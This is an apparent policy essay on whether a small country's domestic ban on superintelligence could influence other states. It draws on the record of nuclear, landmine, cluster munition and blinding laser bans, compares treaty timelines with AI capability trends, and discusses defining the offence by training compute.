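None of the nine nuclear-armed states has abandoned its weapons since negotiators finished the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) in 2017. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles, available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles.

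The world has some 2,700 fewer nuclear warheads now than in early 2017, when SIPRI estimated the total at about 14,900, but the drop doesn't show that the ban is working. The United States and Russia have been dismantling retired warheads since the end of the Cold War, long before anyone drafted the TPNW. That work is slowing down, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising.

All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said France would stop publishing its size. Britain plans to buy 12 American aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, partly reversing its 1990s decision to remove nuclear weapons from the Royal Air Force. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February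 2026.

Nuclear arsenals might have grown faster without the TPNW, though there is little evidence of this. SIPRI's country-by-country summary attributes the pace of nuclear weapons programmes to rivalry, money and technical problems, such as Russia's failed missile tests.

### Statements, allies and investors

The treaty has had more effect on what governments say. In October 2018 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that it would not bind them and denied that it contributed to customary international law, the rules that can bind a state through general practice even if it has signed nothing. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a government that feels it must justify itself is responding to a norm. But a state that objects while a customary rule is forming can usually claim an exemption from it, so the five may only have been protecting their legal position.

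In October 2020, when the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was a few ratifications short of entering into force, the United States wrote to countries that had joined. It called their decision "a strategic error" and said they should withdraw, according to the Associated Press. None did, and the fiftieth ratification arrived within days. American officials evidently thought the treaty could do some harm. But the members were resisting only a request, which is much easier than resisting a tariff.

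The United States has had more success with its allies. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports that the United States pressed Japan to stay out of both the negotiations and the treaty. Japan's delegation attended the opening of the talks, denounced them and left. In March 2025 Japan did not even send an observer to the third meeting of the treaty's members, despite strong criticism from atomic bomb survivors and others in Japan, according to APLN's *Hibakusha's Call*.

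Support for the nuclear ban treaty among NATO countries has also weakened. Four of them observed the first meeting of its members in 2022, three observed the second in 2023, and none observed the third. No ally has had American nuclear weapons removed from its territory because of the treaty. SIPRI reports that several European governments, including Germany's, have instead shown interest in nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones.

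Finance is the one area where costs may have risen. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and ICAN counted 338 banks, insurers and pension funds with substantial investments in nuclear weapons companies in the 2021 edition of their report, and 260 in the 2025 edition. In early 2022 they found 101 institutions with policies that restricted such investment. But the value of investors' shares and bonds in these companies rose from $477 billion in the 2024 edition to $514 billion in the 2025 edition. When one fund sells its shares another investor buys them, and the companies' main customers are governments, so divestment harms their reputation more than their funding.

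### How well public support survives criticism

Supporters of the TPNW also hope that voters will eventually pressure their governments. Two survey experiments tested how public support changes when officials argue against the treaty.

Baron and colleagues surveyed 1,333 people in Japan in August 2019, with quotas for age, gender and prefecture. Everyone read a short description of the treaty. One group of 260 then said immediately whether Japan should join, and 75 percent were in favour, 17.7 percent were against and the rest were undecided. Four other groups first read a reason to oppose the treaty:

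- It might undermine the American nuclear protection that Japan relies on.
- It was a weak institution with no effective way to verify disarmament.
- It might damage the norms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- 74 percent of other respondents opposed it. (This was untrue, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.)

None of these made a detectable difference. Support stayed between 72 and 75 percent in every group.

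Americans were much easier to persuade. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, ran a similar experiment with 1,219 people in the United States. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no errors that undermined it, and reported these effects:

| What respondents read | Change in American support for joining |
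|---|---|
| The treaty is weakly enforced and verified | −19.1 percentage points |
| The United States needs the weapons for protection | −17.0 |
| Other people oppose the treaty | −10.4 |
| The treaty could subvert the norms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 |

Without any of these messages, 58 percent of men and 72 percent of women wanted the United States to join. The first two arguments were therefore enough to eliminate a comfortable majority. The effect of the last one is less certain because, with a standard error of 4.4 points, it could plausibly be due to chance.

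These experiments do not measure what the treaty itself achieved, since every participant had just read about it. Participants also answered right after reading one side's argument, and a campaigner's reply might have won some of them back. Herzog and colleagues also found that the messages had little effect on people's existing opposition to nuclear arms, so many Americans could apparently be talked out of the treaty while still disliking the weapons.

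The results are still discouraging for a small country. Support was firm in Japan, which has no nuclear weapons and whose government has ignored that support, but soft in the United States, which could do something about the problem. An American administration fighting a superintelligence ban could use close equivalents of the two most effective arguments, namely that the country needs superintelligence for protection against China and that nobody could verify a ban.

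Some weapons carry a public stigma. *What makes a weapon too horrific to use*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin in which Americans judged military strikes partly by the type of weapon, even when civilian casualties and effectiveness were the same. But those weapons' reputations formed over many years of war, and people have no such experience of superintelligence.

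### Belgium's two bans

The better evidence for premise 4 comes from landmines. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Negotiators agreed on the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa treaty, two and a half years later.

Belgium was again the first country to act when it banned cluster munitions in June 2006. These bombs, rockets or shells scatter many small bomblets, and bomblets that fail to explode can kill people years later. A treaty followed in May 2008. Petrova's *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development* notes that both treaties went ahead despite opposition from major military powers such as the United States, Russia and China.

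Events other than Belgium's bans may also help explain the two treaties. The international campaign against landmines began in 1992, and the United States stopped exporting mines that year, three years before Belgium acted. Shortly after Belgium's second ban, Israel used large numbers of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon. The casualties there made it much easier for Norway to start negotiations, and would have done so even if Belgium had not passed its ban.

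Belgium was able to show that a NATO member could manage without landmines or cluster munitions because it had something to give up. It had once been a significant producer and exporter of landmines, and its army held more than 100,000 artillery shells filled with bomblets when parliament banned them. Neither ban was symbolic, so other governments could learn more from them than from a superintelligence ban in a country with no AI developer.

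### Landmines outside the treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. By 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey of how well countries follow the treaty. But these countries had agreed to destroy their mines, and premise 4 is about countries that refuse a ban.

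Production has changed the most. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025 the survey listed only 12 countries outside the treaty as producers, and just four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) seemed to be making or developing mines. It listed the other eight, including China and Singapore, because they had not ruled out producing them. The United States had also refused to join the treaty but was not listed.

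Open trade in mines has nearly disappeared. The only examples involving governments in the 2025 survey are American transfers to Ukraine and Iranian advertisements for mines. Use by governments outside the treaty has also become fairly rare. From mid-2024 to October 2025, Russia and Myanmar used mines extensively, and Iran and North Korea reportedly laid them along their borders. The survey did not report use by the other 27 governments outside the treaty, although a country at peace has little reason to lay mines.

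American policy has changed direction repeatedly:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The United States stops exporting anti-personnel mines |
| 1998 | Bill Clinton sets a goal of joining the treaty by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush drops that goal |
| 2014 | Barack Obama limits use to the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Donald Trump removes the limit |
| 2022 | Joe Biden restores it |
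| 2024 | Biden approves two transfers to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders an end to Biden's restrictions |

American conduct was steadier than this for a long time. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States is known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It also removed mines it had stored in Norway, Italy and Spain, which had all joined the treaty. But a restriction is fragile if each new president can cancel it, and a superintelligence ban that lapsed for four years might be no more useful than having no ban.

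#### Bower's argument

The political scientist Adam Bower has made the most developed case that treaties can influence powerful countries that reject them. In *Norms without the Great Powers*, he argues that the Mine Ban Treaty created a new international standard. He finds that the treaty changed its members' behaviour without enforcement by leading states, and also changed the behaviour of major military powers that had not joined, including the United States.

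Bower developed the argument in a 2017 book with the same title. According to E-International Relations' review of the book, several governments outside the mine ban treaty have partly adapted to it and say they support an eventual complete ban. Others have turned to alternative legal rules that permit mines under certain conditions. Bower thinks either response shows that these governments cannot simply ignore the ban.

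He also asks whether the treaty would have done more good if the great powers had joined, and concludes that going ahead without them was not, on balance, a mistake. This seems right for landmines. In 1997 the United States wanted an exception for Korea, and if every country had received an exception for its most dangerous border, the treaty would have prohibited very little.

Bower's second case is the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide and other grave crimes. It also began without the support of the most powerful states, but it has had less effect on them than the landmine ban has. Bower argues that this is partly because the court intrudes more on national sovereignty. It also depends heavily on states' resources, so powerful governments can obstruct it more easily.

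Like the court, a superintelligence ban would probably depend on the cooperation of states that reject it. The United States and China could obstruct it simply by keeping inspectors out of their data centres, whereas a landmine ban can work fairly well if each army just stops laying mines.

#### Cluster munitions

The record on cluster munitions is more mixed. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, saying the political climate had made it hard to get government approval for foreign sales. This is a good example of stigma hurting a company's business enough to change its conduct, in a country that had refused the treaty banning these weapons.

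But the American military kept its existing stocks of cluster munitions, and in July 2023 the United States began sending them to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells. The stigma that had led one company to stop producing the weapons did not prevent the transfers.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Five countries that border Russia have since left the landmine ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced their withdrawals in 2025, giving Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect that December and the other two early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

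Ukraine cannot legally leave the Mine Ban Treaty yet, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the country is at war. It is trying to "suspend" the treaty instead, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful. The 2025 survey found growing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, although the scale was unclear. The United States had stopped exporting such mines in 1992, but it made two transfers to Ukraine in November and December 2024, which Ukraine accepted despite having promised never to acquire them.

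The treaty still has 162 members, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined. But the Marshall Islands and Tonga were unlikely ever to lay minefields, whereas Finland, which left, has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia. The number of members is a poor measure of how much a ban constrains anyone if countries with a use for the weapon are replaced by countries without one.

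Casualties have risen as well. Recorded deaths and injuries fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but MAG reports at least 6,929 in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The total is a poor measure of how governments behave, because it includes other unexploded weapons, and improvised mines cause more casualties than any other type. But casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540.

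These withdrawals show that even sincere supporters can abandon a ban. Finland and Poland followed the rules until they thought a dangerous neighbour had made doing so too risky, and then they gave notice and left. A government that had given up superintelligence might do the same if it believed a rival was about to build it.

### What would have happened without a ban

Some of the decline in landmines would have happened without the treaty. Armies bought fewer weapons of most kinds after the Cold War, and commanders had reasons to dislike mines, which can injure the soldiers who lay them and slow an advance. The countries that joined the treaty were also probably those that valued mines least, so comparing members with non-members would exaggerate its effect.

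Governments have given up anti-personnel mines far more widely than anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty leaves legal. Armies faced the same budget cuts when they bought both types, so the end of the Cold War alone should have led governments to give up both at about the same rate. The gap suggests that the campaign and the treaty made a real difference, although anti-vehicle mines are also more useful against a modern army, which would explain part of it.

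The United States mostly stopped using mines after 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, so Belgium's law and the Ottawa treaty, which came later, can't have caused either change. The American restrictions of 2014 and 2022 are better evidence that the treaty influenced a country that had refused to join it. When the Biden administration announced the 2022 policy, it said it was aligning American practice outside Korea with the treaty's main requirements.

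No nuclear-armed government has done anything similar with the TPNW. Almost nothing has changed, so the treaty can have caused little. The Mine Ban Treaty was affecting what non-members produced and sold within a few years. The TPNW is now more than nine years old, which weakens any argument from its supporters that it needs more time.

### Which ban superintelligence resembles more

The landmine ban constrained some countries that refused it, but the nuclear ban has hardly constrained any. Several differences between the weapons help explain this, and in most of these respects superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons than landmines.

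| Feature | Anti-personnel mines | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the strongest states | Modest | Central to their security | Potentially enormous, so closer to nuclear weapons |
| Substitutes | Several | None that deters as well | Ordinary AI for many purposes, but perhaps none for beating a rival |
| Victims | Thousands every year | Survivors of the 1945 bombings and of testing | None so far, so worse placed than either |
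| What allies want | Most want the weapon gone | Many want its protection | Unclear |
| Effect if one powerful state refuses | Most of the benefit remains | A serious danger remains | Most of the danger may remain, so closer to nuclear weapons |

The strongest states could give up anti-personnel mines with fairly little military loss because they had aircraft, artillery and other kinds of mine. Even so, the countries bordering Russia changed their minds once mines seemed useful again. A government that shares Trump's view of superintelligence as a race to win has a much stronger reason to ignore a ban than the United States had to ignore the one on landmines.

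The availability of substitutes is the most hopeful part of the comparison. A hospital that wants help reading scans or a company that wants cheaper software doesn't need a system more capable than all of humanity. If less capable AI can provide most of the commercial benefits, developers could stop short of superintelligence and still make a great deal of money. Less capable AI would not satisfy a government that wanted superintelligence for a decisive military advantage. A ban might also be hard to maintain if each improvement in ordinary AI was profitable and brought developers a little closer to what the ban prohibits.

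Allies could either constrain a state that refuses a ban or help it resist. Once Norway had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, the United States could not store mines there indefinitely, and allied troops bound by the treaty could not help Americans lay them. But Japan and most of NATO want American nuclear weapons to protect them, so they have mostly helped the United States resist the TPNW. With superintelligence, which they do would depend largely on whether they see it as protection or as a threat to themselves.

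Some of those allies also have unusual power over the development of superintelligence, because American AI companies rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. If the Netherlands restricted those machines, it could raise costs far more than any country did by refusing to store landmines. A small state outside the supply chain would first have to influence the Dutch government.

Supporters also have some hope because private companies build frontier AI. Textron stopped making cluster munitions when sales became too difficult, even though its government still considered them legitimate weapons. AI companies also need customers, investors and staff, and some of their researchers already worry about what they are building. But cluster munitions were a small part of Textron's business. A company that expects superintelligence to be the most valuable product in history would need far more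 pressure to give it up, and its government might pay it to continue.

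## Banning a technology before it exists, and how long a ban takes to spread

Nobody has built superintelligence, so a law against it would be a preventive ban, which prohibits something before it exists or before anyone uses it. By contrast, diplomats wrote the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons after armies had laid millions of mines and nine countries had nuclear arsenals.

Preventive bans are attractive because no government has to destroy a stockpile, retrain its soldiers or explain its past conduct, and few jobs or profits depend on a product that nobody makes. Governments have also dropped weapons partway through development. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt at a treaty had failed. People tend to forget weapons that nobody built, so this kind of restraint is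 probably more common than it looks.

Banning a technology before it exists also has clear drawbacks. Campaigners have no victims to point to and no agreed definition of the technology, whereas someone drafting a landmine ban can examine existing landmines. People can also easily expect enormous benefits from a technology when they haven't yet seen its shortcomings.

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but it already has vested interests behind it because companies profit from each step toward it. A half-finished dust weapon earned nobody any money. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) made a rough guess that the AI industry was about thirty times larger than the market for CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion. The chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion, although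 that figure is the value of its shares, not the size of a market.

Scher, who works on a draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thinks governments might give up superintelligence more willingly than nuclear weapons, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, while a superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger its owner too. This would sway governments only if they believed it, and Scher accepts that AI does not yet have the universally bad reputation of chemical or biological weapons.

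### Blinding lasers, 1973 to 1995

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It tried again with Switzerland in 1986, at an international Red Cross conference. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later talks, says most governments knew nothing about blinding lasers and "thought that such weapons were science-fiction". Sweden also raised the subject at the UN in 1986 and 1987, and met the same indifference.

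The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to collect evidence on the lasers, the injuries they would cause, the psychological effects of sudden blindness, and the law. It had to answer the argument that a soldier is better off blind than dead. When governments agreed to hold a conference in 1995 to revise an existing weapons convention, they mainly wanted to discuss landmines. Sweden pressed them until they left room for new subjects.

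By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser ban. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but the conference was likely to work by consensus, so one opponent could have blocked the ban.

That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser for sale at an arms fair and advertised that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind someone up to a kilometre away. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary supporting a ban. The Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September, and the conference adopted the ban on 13 October.

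The Americans had little to lose by changing their minds. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The army's programme, which the Pentagon cancelled that October, was also small by American military standards, and would have been worth about $250 million in all, according to Arkin.

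The narrow wording also helped. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses, so armies could keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign against autonomous weapons, credits this limit with making the ban acceptable to many major military powers. Michael Matheson, who led the American delegation, made a similar point at a 2022 webinar hosted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Britain and the United States also worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could face war-crimes charges. The final text therefore exempts accidental blinding and makes governments, rather than individual soldiers, responsible for precautions.

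These compromises left gaps. The text exempts incidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment, although a laser aimed at binoculars mainly harms the person looking through them. It also bans using and transferring the weapons but not producing them. Ten countries wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate.

The ban seems to have worked anyway. Doswald-Beck reported in 1996 that Norinco had apparently withdrawn its laser and that there was no evidence of similar programmes elsewhere. The ban took effect in July 1998 and now has 130 parties, according to lagen.nu's *CCW Protocol (IV) on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995* (1995).

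Sweden deserves much of the credit for this, but Doswald-Beck's account does not attribute its success to a domestic ban. Sweden made proposals, kept the subject on the agenda and, on the last difficult evening of the talks, asked for one more round of drafting.

A superintelligence treaty could not copy the main compromise of the blinding laser ban, which was to leave production alone. Governments could accept that because a blinding laser harms nobody while it is in storage. If superintelligence is as hard to control as Sobel says, building it is the dangerous part, so a ban would have to cover production and would need the inspections that the laser negotiators avoided.

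### Human cloning, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN convention against human reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. The convention's prospects looked good because nearly every government opposed such cloning.

Costa Rica submitted a broader draft treaty that would have prohibited all human cloning, including therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos for medical research without intending anyone to be born. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists 45 sponsors of a 2003 resolution supporting Costa Rica's position, including Nauru, Palau and the United States. Belgium's rival group included China and Brazil. The United Nations described Belgium's 2004 text as proposing a convention against reproductive cloning that would leave each country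 to control other kinds of cloning itself.

Neither side got a treaty. To avoid a divisive vote, the UN's legal committee agreed in November 2004 to work on a declaration instead. Italy introduced a text that, according to the United Nations, essentially replaced both treaty proposals. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (Arsanjani 2017, *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*). Fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it, and it was not legally binding.

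The UN News article *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reported that Costa Rica welcomed the committee's vote. Belgium said it would not be bound by a text that had passed so narrowly, and Singapore complained that countries determined to ban therapeutic cloning had hijacked the debate.

The scope of the ban decided the outcome. Almost all governments opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about embryo research. Costa Rica's side insisted on banning both together, which helped prevent a binding ban on cloning babies. Belgium's side could also have conceded, but it was defending research that its members considered valuable. The United States supported the broader ban, but that wasn't enough to get it adopted.

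#### Narrow bans and broad ones

The two cases suggest that a small country should propose a narrow ban. The American bill is broad, like Costa Rica's draft, because its list of precursor traits would prohibit systems that many people already find useful. A law that banned only superintelligence would be closer to the laser ban.

A narrow ban on superintelligence would attract the most governments, but it could also protect them least. Scher, who argues for stopping early, compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, since nobody knows how capable a system can become before it is too dangerous. The laser negotiators, by contrast, knew roughly which devices they were banning. A narrow superintelligence ban might permit everything up to the last step, and developers might not recognise that step until they had taken it.

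### How long earlier bans took

Even a well-drafted ban takes time to spread. The table gives the months from each country's move to the treaty that followed. For landmines, the end date is the treaty's signing in December 1997.

| First move | Months to finished treaty | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's Act, June 1987 (to the TPNW) | 361 | 403 |
| Sweden's proposal to the Red Cross conference, 1986 (to the laser ban) | About 108 | About 141 |
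| Belgium's landmine law, March 1995 (to the Ottawa treaty) | 33 | 48 |
| Austria's Pledge, December 2014 (to the TPNW) | 31 | 73 |

If a small country banned superintelligence in January 2027 and other governments moved as fast as they did after the Austrian Pledge, they would finish a treaty in August 2029, and it would enter into force in February 2033. On the Belgian timetable, they would sign a treaty in October 2029, and it would enter into force in January 2031.

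AI is changing much faster than that. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The calculation for the Austrian interval is:

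31 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 8.6 doublings, and 2<sup>8.6</sup> ≈ 390

If the trend continued, time horizons would grow about 390-fold, or about nine doublings, in the 33 months it took to get from Belgium's law to the signing in Ottawa. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and that would rise to about 10,500 hours, or five years of full-time work. The 48 months from Belgium's law to the treaty's entry into force would allow about thirteen doublings.

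### When superintelligence might arrive

Some forecasters expect superintelligence before any of these treaties would be finished. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that an AI researcher better than any human team would probably exist by the end of 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

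Their main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November.

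These forecasts change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. But in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario. At that pace, the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before a treaty on the Austrian timetable was finished.

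Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he considers it "far from inevitable" that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments.

The writer Ramez Naam doubts the underlying measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared estimates based on METR's tasks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend, it would be only about 18 months behind. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. If he is right, there might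 be enough time for a treaty, although his evidence casts doubt on early dates more than it supports a later one.

### What the comparison cannot show

Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would count as superintelligence. A model that could finish half of all five-year software projects might still be poor at politics or laboratory work, and a system with a much shorter horizon might be dangerous. Extending the trend to February 2033 gives a horizon of about 17,000 working years. No person has ever done a task that long, and nobody could use one as a test.

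Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time itself seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress.

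The treaty intervals are less reliable. Their length depends heavily on where the count starts. Counting from the first humanitarian conference on nuclear weapons, held in Oslo in March 2013, gives the TPNW an interval of 52 months instead of 31. The table also includes only campaigns that ended in a treaty, which excludes Costa Rica's cloning campaign. An interval does not show that the first move caused the treaty, as Belgium's law and the landmine campaign illustrate.

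The date a ban enters into force is also a poor guide to when it starts to have an effect. The Pentagon cancelled its laser programme nearly three years before the laser ban entered into force, while the TPNW has been in force for almost six years without removing a warhead. A superintelligence ban would matter most if the United States and China changed course, which they could do long before a treaty existed or not at all.

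### Whether an incident would speed things up

Supporters can reply that these intervals come from ordinary times. After a frightening AI incident, governments might do in months what usually takes years, and a country that already had a ban would have a text ready.

The laser ban partly supports this. Governments ignored Sweden's call for a ban for most of two decades. Then, without anyone having to be blinded first, the United States went from opposing a ban to accepting one in about nine months, a period in which AI time horizons double about two and a half times. Doswald-Beck says news that the lasers were nearing production helped by ending many ministries' indifference.

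But those nine months followed long preparation. The Red Cross had already published its evidence, diplomats had a draft, and governments had scheduled a conference for other reasons. If the same news had arrived in 1986, governments would first have had to find out what the lasers did. The lesson for a small country is to do this work before an incident, which requires experts and diplomats more than it requires a domestic ban.

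Cluster munitions are a harder test because they had already hurt people. Governments took 23 months to get from Belgium's ban to a treaty, even though the casualties in Lebanon came early in that period. That was fast for diplomacy, but in the same time AI time horizons would double more than six times, an increase of about 84-fold.

An incident could also make governments less willing to accept a ban. When Norinco began selling its blinding laser, the Pentagon could have responded by buying more lasers of its own. It chose a ban partly because it had no real use for blinding people. If Washington learned that a Chinese laboratory was close to superintelligence, it might well speed up its own efforts.

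## What a small state's law could reach

If Washington and Beijing ignored a small country's ban, it would still apply to that country's own land, people and money. Imagine a country of five million with no frontier developer. It has one large data centre that rents computing power to foreign companies, some engineers working in California, and a public pension fund with shares all over the world. Its parliament might pass an Act with six clauses:

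| Clause | What it would require | What it would affect on the day it passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training at home | Nobody may develop superintelligence in the country | Nothing |
| 2. Hosting | Data centres may not rent out computing power for very large training runs | The data centre and its foreign customers |
| 3. Work abroad | Citizens may not help to develop superintelligence anywhere | Perhaps a few dozen engineers |
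| 4. Public purchasing | Public bodies may not buy from companies that are developing superintelligence | Possibly every ministry, hospital and school |
| 5. Public investment | The pension fund may not own shares in such companies | Possibly the fund's largest holdings |
| 6. Treaty | Ministers must seek a worldwide ban and report on their progress | A handful of diplomats |

The clause the Act is named after would change nothing at first. The effect of the other clauses would depend on how the Act identified a forbidden system or company.

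### Defining the offence

Parliament could define the offence by its outcome and forbid anyone to build a superintelligent system. But nobody can be sure that a system meets that description until it exists, which is too late if nobody can control it. A prosecutor who acted earlier would have to prove what an unfinished system would be able to do, and the developer could call equally qualified experts who disagreed.

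Computing power is much easier to measure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but its limits are on the computing power used in training. It would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and any further training of an existing model that takes more than 10<sup>23</sup>. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove it.

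Under the same draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the time they would need to reach the training limit is:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or two years

Someone with a smaller, hidden cluster would need even longer. A data centre the size of the one planned for Southland could do it in about three and a half hours.

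But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would produce what once took eight times as much computing power. The numbers in the draft treaty are guesses, according to its notes, and its director-general could change the limits at once, subject to approval within thirty days. A small state could put its limit in regulations, which ministers can change quickly, but it would need someone qualified to work out the new number.

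A list of forbidden abilities, like the one in the American bill, comes closer to the danger. But testing for those abilities requires skilled testers and access to the model, and a small state may have neither. Companies can also design around a list. When the United States banned "assault weapons" in 1994, partly by listing their features, gun makers removed some of those features and sold similar rifles.

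The imagined country would do best to regulate its own data centre with a limit on computing power, which it could check against chip imports and electricity use. That limit would not help with clauses 3 to 5, which concern companies abroad whose training runs the country cannot measure. For those clauses, it might have to rely on what companies say they are doing. Meta named an AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, so a rule based on stated aims would cover Meta but could miss a rival that had the same plans and did not state them.

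### Whether a refusal would only move the data centre

If a country refused to host large training runs, most of them would probably move elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of the region's main data-centre hubs. Training is easier to move than most data-centre work because it does not have to happen near a model's users.

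A refusal therefore hurts a developer only to the extent that the next best site is worse, for example if it costs 5 percent more to run or opens six months later.

A country that allows training runs can demand information about them. Under the draft treaty, developers would have to report runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations before starting them, and include the training code. If a small state required similar reports as a condition of its permits, it would learn things about frontier training that it could hardly learn otherwise, and it could help test inspection methods for a treaty. Some customers would leave for a country that required less disclosure, but inspecting a data centre may well do more good than turning it away.

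The case for a hosting clause would be stronger if a larger country passed a ban, because the clause would leave developers with one fewer place to move to. The small country also has a reason to pass it early, because a government that bans training after a foreign company has built a data centre may have to compensate the company under an investment treaty.

### Engineers abroad and public purchasing

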